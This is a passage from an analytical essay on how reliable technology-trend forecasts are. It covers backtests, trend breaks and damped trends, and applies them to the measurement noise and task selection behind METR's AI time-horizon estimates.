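The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask specialists. In an expert elicitation, researchers question them in a structured way and record their best guess and a range of outcomes with probabilities. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past elicitations and forecasts from four models based on Moore's law or Wright's law with actual costs in 2019. They made the model forecasts as if from various past years. According to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the study covered six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

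The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a research centre involved in the study. The difference was larger for the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, where the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The experts were overconfident, and Meng and colleagues found that the experts' ranges for 2030 costs were again generally narrower than the models'.

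The median cost forecasts from both historical data and experts were too high for five of the six technologies, which means that progress was faster than either method predicted. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as public policy and market forces pushed many clean technologies forward together. For onshore wind, for example, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that in the five years to about 2020, each doubling of installed capacity cut costs by 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate, which most forecasters had not expected.

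The comparison is also weaker if one wave of policy moved all six technologies, because they are then far from six independent tests. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. Experts may also do better when the question suits their knowledge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts judge how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customised. The method then uses data on other technologies to convert those ratings into a rate of cost reduction. The projected ranges overlapped by 83–100% with the actual past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat.

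The energy forecasts were too pessimistic, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic. It would therefore be a mistake to adjust every extrapolation in the same direction, whether for slower or faster progress.

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, brings together a decade of time-series models from the Oxford group and ends with an agenda for further research. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, took methods that had been backtested on more than 50 technologies and applied them to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers.

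In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied how widely people use a technology, with data on 120 mature ones. They forecast that solar power will supply about 85,000 terawatt-hours in 2050, with a 90% prediction interval from 18,000 to 290,000, a 16-fold range. Testing a method on many technologies shows how wide its intervals need to be, which can be very wide for distant dates.

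### Are time horizons one more technology?

To pool forecast errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that all the technologies follow the same random process and differ only in drift and volatility. If AI time horizons also follow that process, a forecaster can use other technologies to estimate the size of the errors instead of guessing it from a few years of AI data.

There is a reasonable case for assuming that AI follows the same kind of trend as other technologies. The assumption worked for products as different as beer, transistors and solar panels. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than others but follow the same kind of curve. The data also contain several clear trend breaks, which Farmer and Lafond did not model separately, so their forecast errors already include some of the error that breaks cause. The method also requires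 no theory of why a technology improves, which is useful for AI because forecasters disagree about the causes of its progress.

The pattern also appears in measures of performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) draws on decades of performance measurements in about 30 fields of technology, which show roughly exponential growth. In their account, the long-run trend follows the record-breaking results of a whole field, rather than the results of individual products or companies. METR similarly fits its line to frontier models.

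However, nearly all the backtests concern costs. Farmer and Lafond give electricity as an example where cost measures progress well, because a kilowatt-hour is the same product at any date. Cost works less well for television sets, because a modern set does much more than an old one. Only two of the series that Lafond and colleagues used, for milk and cars, measured performance instead of cost. A solar panel can become a thousand times cheaper without doing anything new, but for a time horizon to grow a thousandfold, from one hour to about six working months, a model has to do things that no earlier model could do at any price. A steady fall in the cost of a fixed product is only indirect evidence that such abilities will keep appearing at a steady rate.

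How much this matters depends on what causes forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond argue that inconsistent units add noise, and that cleaner data would have improved their forecasts. A forecaster could use the same method with extra measurement error if time horizons were a noisier measure of an equally regular process. But if longer tasks require abilities that arrive irregularly, the shocks themselves may behave differently, and backtests on costs could not reveal this. The Oxford Martin School has announced a programme that will study how AI capabilities improve, alongside its work on energy, and this may eventually provide a more direct comparison.

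### Which technologies got into the data

The choice of technologies is a further reason for caution. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, but people tend to compile such records for products that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published studies of falling costs, and they warn that a "strong sample bias" limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

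The sample also consists mostly of chemicals. Farmer and Lafond put 39 of their 53 technologies in that group, which includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of raw materials for many of these products. Another decade of data would have given the forecasts a harder test.

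Farmer and Lafond judged whether a technology was improving from its entire record, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. Someone who saw a product become cheaper for six years might have extended the trend, only for the price to climb back. If the rise cancelled the earlier gains, the screening excluded the product, and the failed forecast is missing from the results. Even without such cases, forecasts tended to overestimate progress beyond 11 years, so this tendency might be stronger in a sample chosen without hindsight.

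A similar selection effect may apply to AI. People extend the time-horizon chart because its points have stayed close to a line for years. A measure that had jumped about or levelled off would have attracted fewer forecasts. Even if every AI benchmark followed a random walk, the one with the straightest past would look more predictable than it was. None of these studies estimates the size of the selection effect, but because it favours trends that lasted, the backtests are more likely to understate the error in forecasting a new trend than to overstate it.

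### Faster technologies are more erratic

The largest difference between AI and the technologies in the backtests is how fast they improve. In 48 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, costs fell by less than 12% a year. The five exceptions were laser diodes, memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with a dollar buying about 2.3 times as much each year as the year before. AI time horizons grew 3.3-fold a year at the pace METR first reported and tenfold a year at the recent pace.

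Growth compounds, so drifts give a fairer comparison than yearly factors. DNA sequencing had a drift of 0.84 a year in absolute value, compared with 1.19 for time horizons that double every seven months and 2.31 at the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months. The recent pace is therefore almost three times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the backtest, and nearly five times that of transistors. DNA sequencing also had only 13 years of data, which yielded 28 forecasts, none more than seven years ahead.

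A much larger survey puts AI's rate of improvement near the fastest seen in other technologies, though perhaps not beyond it. Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 fields of technology and estimated how fast each improves. They could not measure performance in most fields, so they relied on a pattern found in 30 fields with good measurements. In those fields, a technology tends to improve faster when its patents are more central in the network of patent citations.

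The estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8% a year, for managing computer networks that link users' machines to central servers. If the top figure is an ordinary percentage increase, it means 3.3-fold growth a year. If it is a drift, like the exponent in Singh and colleagues' formula, it means 9.9-fold growth a year. These two growth rates happen to be close to those implied by METR's older and newer doubling times.

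Most of the fastest-improving fields are software, which makes AI look less exceptional. But Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over the long run. The technologies most like AI therefore have estimated rates of improvement but almost no records to test forecasts against.

Speed matters because faster technologies are also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relation across their 53 technologies:

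volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × speed

Speed means the size of the drift. The line accounts for 87% of the differences in volatility between technologies. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this relation. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return in technology, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. They also fitted a curve in which volatility rises less than proportionally, 0.51 × speed^0.72, but it fits the data somewhat less well. The table extends the line and the curve to the pace of time horizons. For the technologies, growth means how many times more a dollar buys each year.

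| Series | Speed | Growth per year | Measured volatility | Straight-line fit | Curved fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 1.1-fold | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 1.4-fold | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 1.6-fold | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 1.6-fold | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 1.8-fold | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 2.3-fold | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
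| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 1.19 | 3.3-fold | – | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.31 | 10-fold | – | 1.78 | 0.93 |

At the recent pace of time horizons, the two fits give volatilities of 0.93 and 1.78. A typical shock would multiply or divide a year's growth by 2.5 at the lower volatility and by 5.9 at the higher one. Hardly any data exist for technologies that improve this fast, so it is hard to tell which fit is better. Transistors and hard disks were less volatile than the straight line predicts, and DNA sequencing was more volatile.

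The ratio of volatility to speed is safer to borrow than either fit because it does not depend on the choice of scale. For example, measuring ability by the square root of task length instead of task length itself halves both speed and volatility on a logarithmic scale, so their ratio stays the same. For the five fast technologies, the ratio ranged from 0.48 for transistors to 0.99 for DNA sequencing.

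The ratio also converts a forecast error into years of progress. With five yearly changes of data and a forecast five years ahead, the random-walk formula gives a typical log error of 3.2 times the volatility. Divided by the speed, that error is 1.5 years of progress if time horizons improve as steadily as transistors did, and 3.1 years if they improve as erratically as DNA sequencing. If the trend line doubles every seven months, the forecast would be off by a factor of about 6 in the first case and 41 in the second. The errors would be larger if shocks carried over from one year to the next.

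By this standard, the two-year interval around METR's March 2025 forecast was too narrow. For a random walk with the same ratio as transistors, the least volatile of the five technologies, the interval should be more than three years wide. With the ratio of DNA sequencing, it should be about seven years wide.

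## How often technology trends break

The random-walk formula assumes that a technology's drift never changes. In a trend break, either the drift changes permanently or the level jumps, and the change is larger than ordinary scatter would explain. Five technologies whose trends broke for different reasons show how large the resulting forecast errors can be. For each, we can calculate the ten-year forecast someone would have made by extending the line just before the break.

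### Five trends that broke

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Engineers raised it for decades by shrinking transistors. Robert Dennard and colleagues showed in 1974 that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it switches faster while the heat from each square millimetre of chip stays the same. By 2004, engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A chip's power use is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so any further increase in speed meant more heat, and air cooling can remove only about 130 watts. Clock speeds had been growing about 100-fold a decade, and that growth almost stopped.

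Intel introduced a 3.6 GHz chip in 2004. At the old pace, its chips would have reached 360 GHz by 2014. An article that Design & Reuse reprinted that year puts Intel's i7 chips at 3.5 GHz, or 3.9 GHz in short bursts, so the forecast would have been about 90 times too high. The size of the error depends on which years the forecaster used to estimate the pace. In Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006*, clock speeds rise from 60 MHz in 1993 to 3,800 MHz in 2005, and extending that slower growth gives a forecast about 30 times too high.

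In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues warned in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that growth in clock speeds would soon fall from 50% a year to between 12% and 17%. Designers had raised speeds partly by making chips do less work in each step, and there was little room to reduce that work further. Their most conservative scenario had clock speeds of about 5 GHz in 2014, compared with 13.5 GHz in the industry's own roadmap. Related measures did not break. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, that circuits kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled, and the number of transistors per chip also kept growing exponentially.

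The trend in aircraft speed records broke twice in about ten years, first speeding up and then stalling. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record rose by 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year afterwards. The change came when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a new record. The record was 822 mph in 1955, and at the old pace it would have reached about 980 mph in 1965. Instead it reached 2,070 mph. Extending the faster pace from there would have predicted 3,360 mph in 1975, but the record was still 2,070 mph. An American spy plane raised it to 2,193 mph in 1976, and that record stood for decades.

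Faster flight was physically possible, since a rocket plane had passed 4,500 mph in 1967, but it was expensive and few customers wanted it. Armed forces came to rely on missiles and satellites instead. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which burned a lot of fuel and were too loud to fly at full speed over most land. Most airliners today cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

The trend in DNA sequencing broke in the opposite direction, with costs falling faster because of a new method. NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, estimates that a draft human genome cost about $14 million in 2006. If the cost had halved every two years, the pace usually associated with computer chips, it would have been about $440,000 in 2016. The actual cost was below $1,500 by late 2015, so the forecast would have been about 300 times too high. Extending the steeper fall from NHGRI's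 2003 estimate of $50 million, which was for a more finished genome, gives about $200,000 in 2016, still more than 130 times too high.

Sequencing costs began to fall much faster in January 2008, when the centres that NHGRI funds switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. Some of the apparent progress came from an easier task, because the figures from that date are based on comparing each new genome with an existing reference genome, which requires less sequencing than starting from nothing.

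The long fall in solar panel prices paused and later resumed. Prices had fallen for decades, by about 10% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, when Germany greatly increased its subsidies in 2004. Demand for pure silicon outgrew supply, and the price of silicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, according to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008). Wiser's *Global Photovoltaic Market Trend Analysis* (2008) reported that panel prices had been rising since 2003 and that higher profits had led manufacturers to plan large expansions. PV Tech dates the end of the shortage to the beginning of 2008.

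A forecaster extending the line in 2003 would have expected prices to fall by about 40% by 2008, but by then they had not fallen at all. Prices then dropped by more than 80% in about five years, according to pv magazine's *Trina Solar* (2013). By 2013 they were at roughly a fifth of their 2003 level. The line gave 37%, which was too pessimistic by a factor of almost two.

In early 2008, someone who mistook the pause for a lasting break and forecast flat solar prices would have been wrong by a factor of more than five by 2013, compared with 2.6 for Wright's law, which did not account for the shortage. *The dynamics of solar PV costs and prices* (Candelise, Winskel and Gross, 2013) treats such plateaus and sudden falls as a general challenge for technology forecasting.

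The largest error of the five comes from AI. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the computation used to train more than 100 notable AI systems. Training computation doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement of computer chips, and about every six months afterwards. Growth sped up because researchers found that neural networks kept getting better with more computation and companies began to pay for much larger training runs, not because chips suddenly improved faster. A forecaster extending the earlier trend in 2010 would have expected 64-fold growth by 2020. Doubling every six months gives about million-fold growth, 16,000 times the forecast.

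The table converts each error into years of progress at the old pace.

| Trend | Year of forecast | Error after ten years | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2004 | 90-fold | 10 years behind |
| Aircraft speed | 1955 | 2.1-fold | 68 years ahead |
| Aircraft speed | 1965 | 1.6-fold | 10 years behind |
| Genome cost | 2006 | 300-fold | 16 years ahead |
| Solar panel price | 2003 | Almost 2-fold | Up to 7 years ahead |
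| AI training computation | 2010 | 16,000-fold | 23 years ahead |

Ten years into a forecast, a trend that has stopped can be at most ten years behind its old line, unless it reverses, but an accelerating trend can be any distance ahead. The opposite is true when forecasting a date, because a milestone due in ten years can arrive at most ten years early if progress speeds up, but never arrives if progress stops.

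### A search for sudden jumps

These five cases are all famous, so they don't show how common breaks are. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, did the broadest search for breaks. It looked for discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps far above the previous trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group chose the trends it studied. The group collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward for good examples and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes, then looked for historical data on each one. When it described its method, it had not finished investigating about 50 of the suggestions and had dropped many others for lack of data. The published results cover 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, book production and chess programs.

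The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if a researcher also judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

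AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Only 20 of the jumps were robust, and 14 were both robust and large. Those 14 came from ten events, because one invention can affect several trends. Nuclear weapons, for example, increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other trends had no jumps at all, including the energy of particle accelerators and the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current wave of AI, did not produce a ten-year jump in error rates, although the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison.

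The number of jumps researchers find depends heavily on the shape they assume for the earlier trend. When they assumed linear or exponential growth, they found 11 jumps in the size of British warships by one measure and six by another. They found none with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

AI Impacts chose trends because someone suspected that they had jumped, so its figures don't show that about half of all technology trends contain a jump. It describes the figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The average rate of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year is no more reliable, because some records cover many centuries with few data points, which makes jumps look rarer than they would in a shorter, denser record.

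The study also measured only sudden gains, so it would not count the end of rising clock speeds or the pause in solar prices. A change of slope does not count by itself, though some jumps came with one. For example, after a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

A threshold of ten years is also very high for a fast trend. At a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress means 17 doublings, or growth of about 145,000-fold. If AI time horizons jumped from one hour to 11 hours overnight, most forecasts of the next few years would be badly wrong, but AI Impacts would not count the jump because it amounts to only two years of progress. The study is therefore better evidence that huge jumps occur than of how often a jump will seriously affect a time-horizon forecast.

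### Testing for a break

The standard statistical test for a break at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. An analyst fits one straight line to the whole series and adds up the squared deviations from it, giving S₁. Then the analyst fits separate lines to the data before and after the suspected break and adds up the squared deviations from both, giving S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce:

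F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

Here n is the number of data points, 2 is the number of extra constants in the two-line version, and 4 is the total number of constants in that version. With ten data points, F must exceed 5.1 for the break to be significant at the 5% level.

The test is valid only if the date comes from outside the data, such as the year a law took effect. An analyst who picks the date by looking at the chart will choose the place where chance has produced the biggest bend. The alternative is to calculate F for every possible date and use the largest value, which needs a stricter threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) works out how large that value tends to be when there is no break. For a model with two constants and a long record, the threshold roughly doubles, from 3.0 to about 5.9. Analysts usually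 don't test dates in the first and last 15% of the record, because a line fitted to so few points would be unreliable. The search therefore cannot find a break in the most recent data, where a forecaster most needs to know about one.

Like ordinary regression, both versions assume independent deviations, so they can show a steeper slope when a random walk has only had a run of good years. The opposite mistake, taking a trend with a break for a random walk, also happens. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied 14 long US economic series, most of which earlier researchers had taken for random walks. Once he allowed for a single break in 1929, a date he chose from his knowledge of history, he could reject the random walk for 11 of them. When Zivot and Andrews (1992) estimated the date from the data instead, the evidence against a random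 walk became weaker for many of the series and stronger for several others. A few years of data will not settle whether a series is a random walk or a trend with a break, since these studies disagreed even with a century of data.

Comparing growth rates instead of levels avoids mistaking a random walk for a break, but a short record then has very little power. Consider a quantity that doubles every seven months, so that its drift is 1.19 a year, and suppose its volatility is 0.57, the same proportion of its drift as for transistors. With six yearly changes, we can compare the average of the first three with the average of the last three. Even if nothing has changed, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

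0.57 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.47

Because the volatility is estimated with four degrees of freedom, the difference has to exceed 2.78 standard deviations, or about 1.3, to be significant at the 5% level. Neither a doubling of the drift nor three years of no progress after three years of rapid growth would reach this threshold. More frequent measurements could lower it by improving the estimate of the volatility, but only to about 0.9, which corresponds to a doubling time falling from seven months to four.

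### Which breaks a random walk can absorb

A forecaster may not need to detect a small break, because the prediction interval is often already wide enough to contain its effects. Suppose a technology has a drift of 0.5 and a volatility of 0.24, as transistors did, and the forecaster has data on 20 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the log error is 0.93. If the drift falls by a fifth just after the forecast, the value after ten years will be lower than expected by a factor of 2.7, a log error of 1.0. That is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so it looks like an ordinary forecast error.

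Past breaks also widen the interval because they increase the measured volatility. If the quantity had doubled in one of those 20 years on top of its normal growth, the volatility would be 0.29 instead of 0.24, and the interval would be about a fifth wider.

Intervals based on past volatility can miss large breaks. If clock speeds were as volatile as transistors, a 95% interval based on 20 yearly changes would allow for a factor-of-7 error either way. The forecast for 2014 would have been between about 50 and 2,500 GHz, far above the actual 3.9 GHz. With only five yearly changes and the strong carry-over of shocks that Farmer and Lafond used, the factor rises to about 116. The interval then just includes the actual speed, but at 3 to 42,000 GHz it is too wide to be useful. At the same volatility, even that interval would be more than a hundred times too narrow to include the growth in AI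 training computation.

Sudden jumps are even harder to accommodate. For transistors, the ratio of volatility to drift makes a typical yearly shock worth about half a year of progress. At that ratio, ten extra years of progress arriving at once would be a shock of about 20 standard deviations, which a normal distribution essentially rules out. Forecasters can learn from such a break only after it has ruined their forecast. DNA sequencing had by far the highest volatility in Farmer and Lafond's data, probably in part because of the switch in 2008, but a forecaster in 2006 would have had data only from the calmer years before it.

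### Flattening the line

One response to the risk of a slowdown is to build it into the forecast. A damped trend starts with the current rate of growth and then reduces it by a constant proportion each year. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) developed the method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. With the notation used for the random walk, the forecast after t years is

y₀ + μ̂ × (φ + φ² + … + φᵗ)

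where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the line stays straight. If φ is 0.9, growth is 90% of the estimated drift in the first year, 81% in the second and so on. After ten years, the forecast has risen by only 5.9 years' worth of growth, and it can never rise by more than nine. In their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos suggest keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98 per period. With yearly data, that range reduces ten years of growth to somewhere between 3.6 and 9.0 years' worth.

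Damped trends have done well in the M competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues backtest forecasting methods on large collections of real data. In the M3 competition of 2000, which used 3,003 time series, damped trends were more accurate than many far more complicated methods.

The M4 competition of 2018 tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. The damped trend had an average error of 12.7%, relative to the average of the forecast and the actual value, compared with 13.8% for the same method with a straight trend. On yearly series, forecast up to six years ahead, the errors were 15.2% and 16.4%. Forecasting no change gave an error of 16.3% on the yearly series, so by this measure extending the straight trend was no better than ignoring it.

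These results are only indirect evidence about technology. Most of the series come from business, finance and economics, where growth often fades as markets fill up or competitors respond. The competing forecasters' trends were also straight in the original units, whereas a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. Exponential forecasts can overshoot by much more, but Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for technology forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too optimistic, so damping all of them would probably have introduced a bias.

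Damping helps when growth is about to slow. With φ at 0.9, it would have lowered the forecast of clock speeds for 2014 from 360 GHz to 54 GHz, reducing the error from 90-fold to 14-fold. But the same damping would have increased the error from about 300-fold to about 1,200-fold for genome costs, and from 16,000-fold to about 90,000-fold for AI training computation.

The choice can matter a lot. In March 2025, METR forecast a time horizon of one working month by mid-2029, after 4.3 years of growth at the measured pace. With φ at 0.9, the same amount of growth takes 6.2 years, which moves the date to spring 2031. METR has since reported faster growth, so the adjustment would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, at least so far.

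A forecaster with a specific reason to expect a slowdown, such as a limit on the money or electricity available for training, has a case for predicting slower growth than the straight line implies. Otherwise, because the trend could break in either direction, there is reason to widen the forecast interval without moving its centre.

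## How much error the time-horizon measurements contain

Some of what looks like a shock or a break in AI progress may be measurement error. An error in the level, where a model's time horizon is wrong by some number of hours, affects a forecast very differently from an error in the slope, where the doubling time is wrong.

Suppose the measurements multiply every model's true time horizon by the same factor c. Then

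ln h (measured) = ln h (true) + ln c

If every measured horizon is off by the same factor c, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope, so every forecast date shifts by the same amount. The slope is wrong only if the error changes over time. If ln c grows by g each year, the measured slope is too high by g, and the forecast gets worse with every year of lead time. The most harmful errors are therefore the ones that affect new models differently from old ones.

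### Which tasks are in the suite

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the results on the TH1.1 suite depend on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. He considers the selection of tasks the largest source of error. TH1.1 covers task lengths from one second to 30 hours with 228 tasks in about 80 families. Tasks also differ in topic and messiness, so the results depend heavily on which kinds happen to be common at a given length. METR's 95% confidence intervals, which reflect this, often extend a factor of two in each direction.

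All models attempt the same tasks, so models of similar ability share much of this error. But GPT-4's time horizon depends mainly on tasks that take people minutes, and a 2026 model's on tasks that take hours, so changing the tasks can change the slope of the trend line. To turn TH1 into TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed the software in which it runs the models, but this had much less effect. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

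Critics have objected that a handful of tasks determine the whole chart. In *how to game the metr plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the best models of 2025 had time horizons in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Failing those six tasks lowered its time horizon to 59 minutes. Descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to affect METR's results, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the model's time horizon.

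The same post argues that fitting a logistic curve makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. As evidence, it cites shash42's reproduction of the trend from each model's overall success rate alone. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that many other curves give the same trend. Another commenter pointed out that solving one more task continues the trend only if it happens at the right time.

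The choice of fitted curve does not guarantee that the time horizon grows exponentially, as a simplified task suite shows. If the tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours, a range of almost 16 doublings, then solving another 6% of them doubles the time horizon, whatever curve the researcher fits. The time horizon therefore grows exponentially only if the share of tasks solved rises by the same amount each month.

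METR acknowledges that the shortage of long tasks is a problem for measuring individual models. In TH1.1, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Defenders of the chart point out that the trend rests on six years of models and that other benchmarks show similar trends. A critic replied in Transformer, a publication about AI, that those benchmarks share many of METR's weaknesses, such as guessed task times and developers who train models to do well on them. The benchmarks' agreement is weaker evidence for the trend if their errors are correlated.

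A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon. Descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks. When Barry left those tasks out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5–10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that difference came from five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry therefore thinks the high scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how noisy a time horizon is when few tasks determine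 it.

### How long the tasks take people

METR fits its curve as if each task's length were known exactly, but many of the lengths are rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks in TH1.1 with measured human times, excluding the 66 very short tasks. METR relies on estimates for another 66 tasks. It has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

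The estimates can be obviously wrong. A contributor complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data list the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Barry measured the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with times METR measured later. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. Averaging reduces the noise. By his figures, the geometric mean of three people's times on a task should be within a factor of 1.8 of the typical time in 80% of cases.

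Random errors in estimated task lengths raise the 50% time horizons of the strongest models, which depend on the longest tasks, but hardly affect those of weaker ones. TH1.1 has few very long tasks, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task whose length was overestimated than a longer one whose length was underestimated. A model that solves it gets credit for more hours than it should.

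Nobody can remove the noise from the data, but Barry could add more and see what happened. He used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". For each of several amounts of extra noise, he made 200 altered copies of the task lengths and recalculated the time horizons. He then fitted a curve of the form

h with added noise / h as measured = e^(c × λ)

where λ is the added variance as a multiple of the variance already there. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the time horizon with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36% below the published value. The method is imprecise because it extends a trend beyond the data. When Barry doubled the noise variance, the results ranged from no change to a 150% increase, and he could not rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%. Models before Opus 4.5 needed no substantial correction.

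This bias affects only recent models, so it makes growth look faster than it is. The table shows by how much, using only GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, which the calculation leaves unchanged. Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later.

| Reading for Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12.0 hours | 7.7 | 4.6 months |
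| Corrected for noise | 7.6 hours | 7.0 | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 6.9 | 5.0 months |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours | 6.5 | 5.4 months |

Cutting the latest time horizon by more than half lengthens the doubling time by only 18%, because the horizon had doubled more than seven times. METR fits its line to many models, so an error in one model's horizon matters even less. The same error would distort an estimate based on only the past six months much more.

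METR excludes failed human attempts, which biases its time horizons downward because the people who failed would probably have needed longer. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises time horizons by 28–47%. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long for people who already know a project. Which bias matters more depends on whether the forecast concerns newcomers or experienced staff.

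ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals of individual time horizons by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, time horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that error would move a forecast date by a little over four months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

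Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data from METR. If so, the recorded lengths of hard tasks are too short relative to those of easy ones, and the measured line is too shallow. For example, suppose typical experts would match the recorded times on tasks of a few minutes but need twice the recorded time on 12-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 would then be 8.7 doublings ahead of GPT-4 instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would be 4.0 months instead of 4.6. The bias is plausible because METR reports that the people who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks.

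### The shape of the success curve

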